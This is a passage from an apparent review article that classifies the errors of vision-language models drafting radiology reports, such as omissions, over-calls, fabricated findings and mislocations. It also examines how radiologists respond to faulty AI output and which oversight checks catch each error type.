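Models also respond to poor images differently from radiologists, who can ask for a new image. The nine commercial models that Gurram and colleagues tested did ask for one when the image was plain gray, but partial damage may be harder for models to detect. In a test by Cheng and colleagues, models rarely flagged artificially degraded medical images, even when prompted to, and gave inaccurate diagnoses anyway.

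### Omissions and satisfaction of search

Omission is the easiest category to match as an outcome, since identifying it requires only a reference standard and a report. But a radiologist and a model can miss the same finding for different reasons, even in similar circumstances. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* describes an abdominal CT after the removal of an adrenal gland. The radiologist reported a fluid collection at the surgical site but missed blood clots in an artery of the right lung, visible in the uppermost slices. Kim and Mansfield would call this a location error. A model might miss the same clots because it received only some of the slices, in which case advice to check the edges of the scan would not help.

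Another patient in the same review had his stomach removed because of a tumor. The radiologist found a leak where the surgeons had joined the esophagus to the small intestine, but missed a second leak further down and reported the rest of the scan as normal. The review attributes the miss to satisfaction of search, which it explains as a loss of motivation after the first finding. A vision-language model could easily write the same report, but nobody knows how to check whether a loss of motivation caused the model's error.

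Early stopping is easier to test than motivation, though the evidence is indirect. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, asked 1,250 people and three small Google models whether pictures contained a solid yellow square or cube among as many as 255 other shapes. Searches that were hard for people were generally hard for the models too (the rank correlation between their error rates was 0.82). But in all except the easiest searches, people took longer and made fewer errors when there was no target. The models instead tended to favor one answer. In one type of search with 256 shapes, they missed about half of the targets and almost never reported one that wasn't there, while in another they tended to answer "present" whether or not there was a target.

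The researchers suggest that models may not have a human-like quitting threshold, the point at which a person gives up searching. Their experiment was a poor test of this, because the models had to answer with a single digit and could not search for longer. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) reports a closer match between people and larger models. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet easily found targets with one unique feature, and their performance declined, as people's does, when only a combination of features identified the target. This similarity does not show that the causes are the same, because almost any system that has to combine color and shape would have difficulty picking out a yellow square among yellow circles and blue squares.

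When a model's report leaves out a second finding, the error is therefore an omission. Calling it satisfaction of search requires the paired test that Berbaum's group used on radiologists. Shin's experiments changed only the instruction, so they resemble framing more than satisfaction of search. In framing, the stated reason for an examination narrows what the radiologist reports. In one case from the pictorial review, a woman with a history of kidney stones had a CT scan to look for more stones. The radiologist reported a shrunken kidney and overlooked signs of a perforated colon cancer.

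### Over-calling and fabricated findings

Radiologists have never agreed on how to classify over-reading. Brady notes that Renfrew counted it as faulty reasoning, whereas Kim and Mansfield paired it with complacency. Both choices assume that the reader saw something and misjudged it, which may not be true of a model. The category therefore needs a test, in which a radiologist checks the image for a feature that someone could have mistaken for the falsely reported finding. If the radiologist can point to one, the error is an over-call; otherwise, it is a fabricated finding.

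The weakness of this test is that chest films are full of shadows, and a radiologist who is asked to find a nodule-like one will often succeed. A control can correct for this. Researchers would attach the same false statements to other patients' films that also lack the finding, and ask radiologists to point again. Suppose they can point to something for 60 percent of the model's false findings on the original films and for 45 percent on the control films. If they can always identify a true over-call, and if x is the share of false findings that are over-calls, then

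x + (1 − x) × 0.45 = 0.60, so x = 0.15 / 0.55 ≈ 27 percent

The uncorrected figure would have been more than twice as high.

A plausible feature may not have influenced the model's answer. Researchers can test this by covering the feature and running the model again, then checking that covering a patch of the same size elsewhere leaves the answer unchanged. With CT, they should also vary the display window, the range of densities shown as shades of gray. The woman whose calcified nodule looked like an aneurysm was misdiagnosed partly because the radiologist had not adjusted this setting. A model usually receives an image with the window already chosen.

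Radiologists, like models, report findings that do not exist, though they are commonly said to do so rarely. In the reader study by Gurram and colleagues, the radiologist reported a lesion on 5 of 29 unedited images counted as lesion-free (17 percent, 95 percent confidence interval 6 to 36). This rate does not clearly differ from the nine models' average of 23.5 percent on a larger set. The study was artificial, with one radiologist and many edited images, and some of the findings counted as false may have been real. In the full test, at least seven of the nine models reported a lesion on 26 of the 288 images counted as lesion-free, and Gurram and colleagues suspect that some of those reports were correct.

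Examples of radiologists reporting something with no basis in the image are harder to find. The best evidence is Lim and colleagues' comparison in Seoul, in which statements that nobody could have derived from the film were rarer in the radiologists' reports than in any model's. But the radiologists' reports were very short, which left little room for invention. In the pictorial review, a radiologist described a coughing woman's CT as showing residual tumor and scarring from radiotherapy, though she had had neither cancer nor radiotherapy. The radiologist had invented a medical history to explain real changes, which came from years of breathing smoke from burning plant matter or similar fuels. A typing error can also produce a finding with no visual basis, for example when someone leaves out the "no" in "no fracture". The claim that radiologists rarely fabricate findings is plausible, but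 studies that count only false positives cannot confirm it.

### Lack of knowledge

A case from the pictorial review shows what Kim and Mansfield meant by lack of knowledge. A resident reading a CT scan of a man with poor circulation in his left leg saw that the main artery of the thigh was thin and ended at the knee, and concluded that it was blocked. A senior colleague recognized a rare variant, a persistent sciatic artery, in which a different vessel supplies the lower leg. That vessel was clotted along its whole length. The resident had seen the abnormality but did not know about the variant.

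A model that made the same mistake might have failed at any of several points. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, developed a way to separate them, using photographs of celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. They asked four open models questions such as where an insect comes from, and removed any question that a model could answer from a blank canvas. The remaining questions went through up to three checks:

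1. **Recognition.** The model must answer "yes" when asked whether the image shows the correct insect and "no" for three wrong ones. A model that always answers "yes" fails, and one that guesses at random passes only one time in 16.
2. **The original question.** If the model recognizes the insect, does it answer correctly?
3. **The question with the name supplied.** If the answer was wrong, the model receives the question again with the insect's name in it. A correct answer now means that the model had the fact but could not retrieve it from the picture. A second wrong answer counts as a missing fact.

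To study failures of perception, they also degraded images that the models had recognized until recognition failed.

| Result | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognize the subject | 6–26% | 9–23% |
| Recognized it, but could answer only when given the name | 13–21% | 14–21% |
| Recognized it, but could not answer even with the name | 51–64% | 37–38% |

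The ranges cover the four models and exclude the artificially degraded images. The large share of missing facts partly reflects the questions, which require specialized knowledge. The middle row is more useful for radiology because it covers answers where the model had the fact and needed only the name, even though these errors look like ignorance.

To apply the first check to the leg scan, a tester would ask the model whether the image shows a large artery running down the back of the thigh, along with three questions about vessels that are not there. If the model passed, the tester would name the persistent sciatic artery in the next prompt and ask about the circulation again. The proportions might differ for medical images, which Vo and colleagues did not use. They warn that a model might recognize something too coarsely to answer a detailed question about it, and that their labels describe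 test results, not proven causes.

Matching a remedy to each kind of failure raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points. This supports the scheme less than the size of the gain suggests, because GPT-5 carried out the remedies, which included supplying relevant facts that the tested model appeared to lack, and those cases contributed the largest share of the improvement in most settings. Signals inside the models were also barely better than chance at predicting whether a model lacked a fact or had it but could not retrieve it.

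Reading a wrong answer cannot replace these checks. For *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025), two neurologists classified 100 wrong answers about neurological cases and attributed 51 percent to reasoning, 27 percent to perception, 13 percent to hallucinated findings and 9 percent to gaps in knowledge. They defined a reasoning failure as a correct observation followed by a wrong inference. The resident's report on the leg would fit that definition, even though he erred because he had never learned about the variant.

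### What the radiology list lacks

Kim and Mansfield's list needs new categories for fabricated findings, mislocation, and five other problems. Most of those five have some counterpart in radiologists' work.

**Ungrounded answers.** The radiologist who reported the rest of the scan as normal after finding one leak may not have checked it. Models can skip this check for every patient. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced chest films with a photograph of a cat, the three vision-language models that normally used the films said "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding. They could therefore give correct "no" answers without seeing a chest film. Grounding also varies by finding. When the film was swapped for one with the opposite label, the four systems that used the image changed 67 to 92 percent of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation, but three of them changed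 only 2 to 6 percent of their answers about collapsed lung tissue. "Ungrounded" should therefore describe a model's answers about one finding, not the model as a whole.

**Invented measurements.** Radiologists can mistype a number or copy an old one, but they normally measure on a system that has the image's scale. A model often receives an ordinary picture file without that scale, so it cannot work out a size in millimeters from the picture alone. Wang and Li counted invented details of all kinds, and Gemini 3 Flash produced nearly a third of them.

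**Self-contradiction.** A radiologist's summary can also contradict the findings above it, for instance by confusing left and right. Wang and Li found few contradictions, and one model, InternVL2, produced about 40 percent of them. A related fault is a conclusion too vague to use. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) describes models that reason correctly almost to the end and then hedge with "possibly" or "consistent with". Similarly, a radiologist in the pictorial review correctly described the signs of heart failure in a young woman's scan but drew no conclusion from them, and she was short of breath within six hours.

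**Stock phrasing.** LLaVA-NeXT wrote two-thirds of the passages that Wang and Li classed as generic template text, so the problem may mainly affect particular models. When radiologists use stock phrasing, the consequences can be serious. A man with a history of throat cancer had repeated neck scans, and each report mentioned the same harmless scarring at the top of his lungs. The reports didn't mention a nodule growing within the scars until it was large, and it proved to be lung cancer.

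**Different answers on repeated runs.** Radiologists have this problem too, and often contradict their own earlier readings. In the tests by Datta and colleagues, GPT-5's answers agreed fairly well from run to run, while the measure of agreement for Claude Opus 4.1 was about zero. That figure is misleading because the statistic compares differences between cases with differences between runs. It is unreliable when nearly every score is the same, and Claude scored almost nothing on every run. Inconsistency is easier to study in a model than in a radiologist, because the model can read the same film ten times in an hour without remembering it.

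The clearest difference is that radiologists' errors of this kind usually start from something real, such as a scar or an earlier report. Some models describe a film that nobody supplied, which a radiologist would not do.

### A coding procedure

A hospital or research group could classify a model's errors in five steps.

1. **Split the report into statements.** Each should make one claim that can be true or false. "Small left effusion, unchanged" contains claims about presence, size, side and change over time, and a coder may need to separate them. The coder also lists every finding in the reference standard that the report leaves out.
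2. **Compare each statement with the image and the reference standard.** The coder should not know whether a model or a radiologist wrote the report.
3. **Name the outcome.** The main options are correct, omission, over-call, fabricated finding, mislocation, wrong interpretation, invented measurement, invented comparison and self-contradiction. Stock phrasing is an additional note, because a stock phrase may be true.
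4. **Rate the severity.** The rating should reflect the worst plausible result if nobody corrects the statement.
5. **Assign a cause only after a rerun with a changed prompt or image.** Until then, the entry is "cause unknown".

An error's severity should not depend on what happened to the patient. The woman with the supposed aneurysm was rushed to specialists, who found no aneurysm but discovered and treated the abnormal vessels in her airways. She coughed up no more blood during a year of follow-up. The error helped her, but the same error could lead to a needless invasive procedure for another patient.

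Three severity steps are probably enough: no effect on care, an unnecessary test or short delay, and wrong treatment or dangerous delay. Coders still need to check their agreement carefully. Wang and Li report that human and automated ratings were within one step of each other 97.1 percent of the time, but two raters choosing at random on a three-step scale would be that close 78 percent of the time.

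Before the rerun, the coder should repeat the original input several times as a baseline, because a false finding that appears in only some runs may disappear after a change that had no effect. Some systems return the same answer each time, so Zhang, de Winter and colleagues added between one and ten dots to the prompt, which is enough to vary some models' answers.

### A worked report

In this invented example, a man has fallen from a ladder. A model receives one frontal chest film, without earlier images, and an instruction to describe all findings. A CT scan from the same day is the reference standard.

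| Statement in the draft | What the patient has | Outcome | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "There is a right pleural effusion." | Effusion on the left | Mislocation | 3 |
| 2. "There is a nodule in the left upper lung." | Calcified end of the first rib | Over-call | 2 |
| 3. "A feeding tube ends in the stomach." | No tube | Fabricated finding | 1 |
| 4. "The heart is normal in size." | Normal heart | Correct | – |
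| 5. "There is no pneumothorax." | Small pneumothorax on the right | Omission, worded as a denial | 3 |
| 6. "The effusion is unchanged." | No earlier film supplied | Invented comparison | 3 |
| *Not mentioned* | Broken rib on the right | Omission | 2 |

The fabricated tube is the strangest error but the least dangerous, because anyone at the bedside can see that the patient has no tube. The harmless-looking word "unchanged" could lead a doctor to dismiss fresh bleeding as old fluid.

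The coder then runs the original input ten times and each changed version ten times. The results are also invented.

| Statement | Original input | Change | After the change | Entry under "cause" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Effusion on the right | 10 of 10 | Mirror the film, so that the fluid is on the right | 10 of 10 | The side does not depend on the film |
| 2. Nodule | 9 of 10 | Cover the rib end; as a control, cover an equal area elsewhere | 0 of 10; control 9 of 10 | Rib end mistaken for a nodule |
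| 3. Feeding tube | 2 of 10 | None | – | Unknown; unstable answer |
| 4. Normal heart | 10 of 10 | Substitute a film with an enlarged heart | 9 of 10 | Correct but ungrounded |
| 5. No pneumothorax | 10 of 10 | Ask directly about a pneumothorax; as a control, ask again with it erased | "Yes" in 9 of 10; control 1 of 10 | Detectable on request, but left out of the report |
| 6. Effusion unchanged | 8 of 10 | State that no earlier film exists | 0 of 10 | Missing context filled in |
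| *Broken rib omitted* | 10 of 10 | Erase the effusion and the pneumothorax | 10 of 10 | Unknown; no sign of satisfaction of search |

The tube is an example of why the baseline matters. If the coder had changed the prompt and run it only once, there would have been an 80 percent chance of the tube being absent even if the change had no effect.

A coder with only Kim and Mansfield's list would probably have classified the missed pneumothorax and the missed broken rib as both under-reading and satisfaction of search, since the report mentions another abnormality. In the reruns, the model could detect the pneumothorax when asked about it, but it missed the broken rib even when the other abnormalities were absent. The coder would also not have flagged the fourth statement, which is correct for this patient but would be wrong for the next patient with an enlarged heart.

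These entries apply to one film. Claims about a model's general behavior would need the same tests on many films, which most hospitals could afford only for a sample of serious errors. Some commercial products may not let users change the prompt.

### Keeping or dropping the human names

The best argument for radiology's vocabulary is that clinicians already use it. A model's developers may call an error a "phantom lesion" or "fabrication" when a radiologist would call it an over-call, and the different names make it hard to compare models with each other or with radiologists. Radiology departments also already discuss missed and over-called findings in case reviews, and staff could include a model's drafts without learning a new scheme. However, these comparisons and reviews don't require the names for causes, and "omission" and "over-call" are enough for an audit.

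Names for the causes of human error are useful because they suggest experiments. Inattentional blindness led Shin to compare narrow and open instructions, and the experiments with false earlier reports test something very like satisfaction of report. In both cases, the analogy produced a testable prediction, and models failed in ways that resembled the human error.

Naming an error can lead people to choose a remedy before anyone has tested the cause. "Complacency" suggests a warning to be careful, but the warnings that Gurram and colleagues gave three models did little to reduce their reports of erased lesions. "Premature closure" suggests more time to think, but in tests by Datta and colleagues, GPT-5 did hardly any better with more reasoning effort. "Lack of knowledge" suggests more medical training, but supplying the name of the finding might be enough. These remedies may work on some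 models. Their record with radiologists is also mixed, since radiologists who are aware of a bias often still show it.

The names of human error categories are therefore harder to justify as diagnoses in an error report than as hypotheses. An audit form can separate the two uses by having one field for a suspected cause and another for a tested cause, and by requiring anyone who fills in the second field to state which change in the prompt or image supports it.

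## Studies of clinicians working with faulty AI output

Errors in a report drafted by a model reach the patient when the radiologist who signs it does not catch them. One reason people miss such errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over their own judgment or other evidence. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes two forms that Mosier and colleagues distinguished. In a commission error, a person gives up a correct judgment because of a wrong automated cue, so a false finding in the draft can end up in the signed report. In an omission error, a person misses something because the automation did not flag it, so the radiologist can miss a finding that the draft leaves out. There is much more evidence about false findings and wrong diagnoses than about omissions.

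### False alarms from detection software

Most of the older experiments used narrow software, which marks one kind of abnormality or gives a score but writes no report. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct about 20 percent of the time, moderately experienced ones 25 percent and very experienced ones 46 percent. The right and wrong suggestions were for different mammograms, so harder images may explain some of the drop. Sánchez's 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that experiments of this kind do not establish how large or lasting the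 harm is.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without software that marks aneurysms, so differences between images did not affect the comparison. Some of the marks were false and pointed to harmless variants, such as a funnel-shaped widening where one artery branches off another. Radiologists call this type of error over-calling.

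| Readers | Scans with false marks rated unremarkable, without software | The same scans, with software |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The false marks clearly influenced the inexperienced readers. It is less certain that experience protects against this, because each group apparently had only three readers. Even the very experienced readers found 11 of the 30 scans suspicious without the software, so these were not easy cases.

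Software can also find real abnormalities that readers would miss, so a study of false marks alone cannot show whether the software does more harm than good. *Comprehensive deep learning-assisted multi-condition analysis of knee MRI studies* measured both effects. With assistance, the sensitivity of inexperienced residents rose from 53 to 73 percent and their specificity fell from 78 to 74 percent. For experienced residents, sensitivity rose from 72 to 78 percent and specificity fell from 84 to 81 percent. Only the inexperienced group became more accurate overall.

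The knee residents also agreed with each other more when they used the software. Kappa rose from 0.17 to 0.53 in the inexperienced group and from 0.37 to 0.52 in the experienced group. This may reflect better reading, but residents who follow the same program will also tend to make the same mistakes, so two readers who have both seen the same AI output are a weaker check on each other than two who have not.

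The results for chest films depend on the software and the reader. In a 2023 study from Seoul, readers with highly accurate software raised their sensitivity per lesion from 0.53 to 0.63 and their specificity from 0.88 to 0.94, while less accurate software brought no improvement, according to Imaging Technology News (2023). RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* adds that readers accepted more suggestions from the accurate software, so they could apparently tell, at least roughly, which program was more reliable. Gaube and colleagues found that whether wrong advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert made no difference to clinicians' accuracy. In another of their studies, annotated advice helped internists and emergency physicians, according to Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. Radiologists became more confident, but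 their improvement was small and not statistically significant.

The best evidence for narrow software comes from breast screening. In MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women, the software certainly made mistakes, but screening with AI support had a sensitivity of 80.5 percent, compared with 73.8 percent for standard double reading, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. These results may not carry over to vision-language models, whose drafts cover the whole image and may also give reasons. A mark on a mammogram concerns only one place and one disease, and the radiologist can dismiss it at a glance.

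### Wrong diagnoses with convincing reasons

Song and colleagues tested the effect of those reasons in an experiment published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers interpreted 100 chest cases, including radiographs, CT, MRI and PET scans, first alone and then with a language model's suggested diagnosis and written rationale. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* reports that the cases came from a Korean teaching collection, that readers chose among several possible diagnoses, and that the model assisting them was chosen at random from two.

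GPT-5 received clinical information and a radiologist's written description of the images, and was right in 76 percent of cases. GPT-4o received the same clinical information and the images themselves, and was right in 27 percent. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* attributes the difference to the radiologists' descriptions, but the two models also differ in ability, so the experiment cannot show how much the descriptions contributed. The descriptions also limit what can be learned from GPT-5's errors, most of which were probably interpretive because a radiologist had already identified the findings.

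Song and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and an odds ratio is the factor by which something multiplies those odds.

| Factor | Reader's response | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Better rationale | Rejects a correct suggestion | 0.79 |
| Better rationale | Accepts an incorrect suggestion | 1.71 |
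| More expertise | Accepts an incorrect suggestion | 0.54 |
| More confidence in own reading | Accepts an incorrect suggestion | 0.80 |
| More confident model | Interacts adequately with the model | 3.82 |
| More expertise | Interacts adequately with the model | 2.06 |

A better rationale thus made readers more likely to follow the model whether it was right or wrong. The effect on accuracy depends on how often the model is right. To illustrate with invented starting percentages, suppose readers reject 30 percent of correct suggestions and accept 40 percent of incorrect ones. If the odds ratios apply to one step on the five-point scale for rationale quality, a one-step improvement would reduce the rejections to about 25 percent and raise the false acceptances to about 53 percent. In 100 cases with the better model, readers would accept between three and four more correct suggestions and about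 three more incorrect ones, so the gain and the loss would almost cancel out. With the weaker model, they would accept one more correct suggestion and about ten more incorrect ones, which is why good explanations from a poor model are a particular danger.

The model misled readers in one case and helped them in another. A 50-year-old woman had a chest wall mass that was a solitary fibrous tumor of the pleura. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a different tumor, with a rationale that scored 4 out of 5, and four of the five readers accepted it. In Kim and Mansfield's terms, this was faulty reasoning, since the mass was real and only the diagnosis was wrong, so a reader could not catch the error by checking that the mass was there. In the other case, a man had diabetes and a cough, and three of the five readers initially chose the wrong diagnosis. All five chose mucormycosis, a fungal infection,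 after the model correctly suggested it and cited a ring-shaped sign on his CT scans.

Readers made better decisions when the model was more confident. This effect can help only if more confident answers are also more accurate, which was often not the case for the models that Wang and Li tested. Model confidence also mattered less to the expert readers in Song's study.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied the format of the AI's explanations rather than their quality. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image, and asked them to diagnose each case in their own words. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely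 diagnoses in order, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Format of the advice | Gain in accuracy over no advice, in points | GPT-4's diagnosis followed when right | GPT-4's diagnosis followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the last gain was statistically significant. For the list of five diagnoses, "followed" refers to the one at the top. The ranges depend on whether the explanation was right. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists notice when the model is wrong, and that a list of five makes them less likely to think of a diagnosis not on it.

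The evidence for that explanation is weaker than it looks in the table. Judging from its accuracy, GPT-4 was wrong in only four cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with the diagnosis alone and seven with the list. Some wrong diagnoses are more tempting than others, so the gap between 30 and 80 percent may partly reflect which cases GPT-4 got wrong. Radiologists who would have made the same mistake without advice also count as having followed it. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had an advantage, with accuracy of 94 percent against 96 percent for the list. But these were apparently only eight cases, and mostly easy ones, since radiologists without advice were right 78 percent of the time.

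The two studies' findings about explanations can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Step-by-step reasoning gives a radiologist more statements to check, and a plainly false one may expose a wrong diagnosis. If all the statements are plausible, as with the supposed sarcoma, the reasoning makes the wrong diagnosis more convincing.

Radiologists rarely rejected a correct diagnosis because its explanation was wrong. When the output included step-by-step reasoning, they followed 94 percent of the correct diagnoses that came with an incorrect explanation. The experiment recorded only their diagnoses, so they may have noticed the faulty explanations and ignored them. In a draft report, a false explanation is still an error that someone has to remove, even if the diagnosis is correct.

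Wrong advice can also affect treatment without affecting the reading. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which residents assessed breast images with risk estimates from a language model. Wrong estimates did not significantly reduce the accuracy of their BI-RADS categories, but made their management decisions worse. In 19.4 percent of the cases in which residents had chosen the right category, they changed the management plan to follow the wrong estimate. They chose a wrong category but kept the right plan in only 4.3 percent. A reviewer who compared only the categories with the images would have missed most of the harm.

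Training in how AI works does not reliably prevent such errors. Sánchez reviews a trial in which physicians with this training were still misled by a model's wrong advice. He also describes the opposite problem, in which physicians gain little from good advice. In a randomized trial with written cases, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. A hospital that only warned its staff against trusting a model could make them even less likely to benefit from good advice.

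### What the AI leaves out

An omission should be harder to catch than a false finding. If a draft report describes a false nodule in the left upper lung, the radiologist knows where to look and may be able to refute it with one look. To catch an omitted nodule, the radiologist has to search the whole image, as if there were no draft.

The closest measurement of how well people catch both kinds of error does not support this expectation, although it concerns text. Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review the messages. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The equal rates may not hold for images, because a physician can compare a message with a written record line by line, while a radiologist has no written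 list of what a scan shows.

Sánchez also reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI system missed a cancer. To show that the system caused the misses, an experiment has to compare readings of the same cancers with and without it, because the cancers that software misses tend to be faint, and radiologists miss faint cancers more often even without the software. Suppose unaided radiologists report 90 percent of the findings that a model includes in its drafts and 70 percent of those that it omits. With the drafts, they report 95 and 55 percent. The drafts lowered the detection of omitted findings by 15 points, but comparing 95 with 55 percent would suggest a loss of 40.

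Even that drop could have two causes. The radiologist may have trusted the draft to be complete, which would resemble satisfaction of report, or a finding mentioned in the draft may have made another one harder to find, as in satisfaction of search. Experimenters could separate these by using two drafts of the same scan that both omit the lesion, with only one correctly reporting another abnormality. If radiologists missed the lesion equally often with both, the correctly reported finding would not be the cause. The two drafts would have to be equally long and detailed, since a longer one may look more complete.

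Berbaum and Caldwell's tests of computer prompts came close to this design, and satisfaction of search was about as large with the prompts as without them. A correct mark on one lesion therefore did not make readers much worse at finding another, nor did it help them. But that software was narrow and produced no text. A draft report that covers the heart, lungs and bones in turn may give a stronger impression that someone has already checked everything.

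The wording of a draft probably also matters. A draft with the words "No pneumothorax" and one with no mention of the pleura can both omit a collapsed lung, but a radiologist can check the explicit denial. The denial may also be more persuasive than silence. Studies that record only whether the final diagnosis was right, such as those by Song and Spitzer, cannot separate these effects. Neither of those two studies reports false findings separately from omissions.

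Systems that receive only a reader's description of a scan cannot correct the reader's omissions. In a 2026 experiment that AuntMinnie describes, 12 readers wrote down what they saw on 40 brain MRI scans, and GPT-4.1 suggested diagnoses from their descriptions. Its accuracy depended closely on the quality of the descriptions. If the reader missed a lesion, the model had no information about it and could only suggest a diagnosis that fit the other findings. Suggestions based on the readers' text still improved accuracy in chest imaging in another paper by Song's group, especially among residents, according to Omnicuris. Presumably, they helped the residents interpret findings they had already seen.

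### Draft reports in practice

The most favorable result for AI-drafted reports comes from Aidoc, which develops the drafting system First Read. On November 30, 2026, Aidoc announced a preliminary study of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Independent subspecialist radiologists reviewed the finished reports without knowing which ones their colleagues had written with First Read.

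| | Chest X-ray, without First Read | Chest X-ray, with First Read | CT, without First Read | CT, with First Read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer agreed with the report | 93.9% | 96.2% | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 4.8% | 3.3% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| *Other disagreements (the remainder)* | *1.3%* | *0.5%* | *1.1%* | *0.6%* |

Aidoc describes the change in the middle row as a 31 percent reduction for chest X-rays and a 45 percent reduction for CT, which amounts to 15 fewer important discrepancies per 1,000 chest X-rays and 20 fewer per 1,000 CT scans. The rates without First Read are close to the 3 to 5 percent that Brady gives for everyday work, so the comparison group did not perform unusually badly.

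This is a better test of safety than a benchmark, because it measures the reports that radiologists produced after seeing the drafts. The sample is large and the reviewers were blinded. But the company has an interest in the result, and First Read may not have caused the difference in rates. If better radiologists used it more, or radiologists used it mainly for simpler examinations, the reports written with it would have had fewer discrepancies anyway. Random assignment would rule this out. The system is still investigational. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration gave the chest X-ray version a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up a device's review but is not an approval.

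Other studies of AI assistance have mostly found that it saves time without making reports more accurate. From November 2023 to April 2024, radiologists at Northwestern University used a model that drafted reports on all plain X-rays. The researchers compared these with matched X-rays that radiologists had reported without the model, and had colleagues review a sample. The drafts saved about 15 percent of documentation time and made no significant difference to clinical accuracy, according to AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*. Northwestern had developed the model, so this was not a fully independent test either. A crossover study by Lemke and colleagues also found that AI made chest X-ray reading faster but not more accurate, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*.

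An unchanged error rate suggests that radiologists corrected enough of the drafts' mistakes to keep up their usual standard. But the rate would also stay the same if drafts prevented ten misses by pointing out findings and caused ten others by leaving findings out, although different patients would be harmed. Researchers can detect this only by counting errors by type and comparing each final report with its draft.

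In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists received suggestions from a vision-language model while they wrote their reports. Two of them accepted 68 and 66 percent of the suggestions, and the third accepted 41 percent. The radiologists were selective, but these rates don't show whether they selected well, because a rejected suggestion may have been correct. The differences between them also fit an earlier finding that assistance from narrow AI software makes some radiologists more accurate and others less so, which Thompson (2024) summarizes in *AI Can Help or Hinder a Radiologist's Accuracy, Study Finds*.

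About one in eight of the drafts written by MAIRA-X had a missing sentence, which a radiologist checking the draft would have to notice. Sharma and colleagues found more than one omission in 1.3 percent of the drafts and 0.8 percent of the original reports, a difference within the margin of error. Their reviewers were grading the reports and knew that they were looking for mistakes. A radiologist with a long worklist may read less carefully after seeing seven acceptable drafts in a row.

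## Oversight measures matched to error types

Comparing each sentence of a draft with the image can expose false findings but not omissions, so different types of error need different checks.

| Error in the draft | Check most likely to catch it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Searching the image without relying on the draft | It takes time, and people miss findings too |
| Fabricated finding | Pointing to the evidence in the image | It does not work for denials such as "no fracture" |
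| Over-call | Pointing to the feature, then judging again what it means | The feature is real, so the second judgment may repeat the error |
| Mislocation | Comparing the side and region with the image | A report that repeats the wrong side throughout looks consistent |
| Invented comparison or measurement | Checking whether the model received an earlier film or a scale | It cannot judge a comparison with a film that exists |
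| Contradiction between findings and conclusion | Having a language model read the report | It raises false alarms |
| Ungrounded answer | Running the model again on a changed image | It requires extra runs and suitable images |

### Omissions and the order of reading

A radiologist can search the image before or after opening the draft. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two orders in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists who used an AI tool to identify findings on X-rays. Those who recorded their own answers before seeing the tool's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the tool. Reading first seems to weaken automation bias, but readers also lose some of the tool's correct advice.

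The finding about time may not apply to draft reports. A radiologist who dictated a full report before opening the draft would have little use for the draft. Listing the abnormalities briefly instead would take less time, but could still cancel the saving. The drafts at Northwestern saved about 15 percent of documentation time, or 27 seconds on a report that takes three minutes, which is less than the time needed for a half-minute list.

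Having radiologists read the images before they see the model's draft should help more with omissions than with wrong diagnoses. If the radiologist has already listed a nodule, it stays on the list even if the draft omits it. A persuasive wrong diagnosis is harder to resist. Song's readers also interpreted each case alone first, yet four out of five accepted the model's wrong diagnosis of the chest wall tumor.

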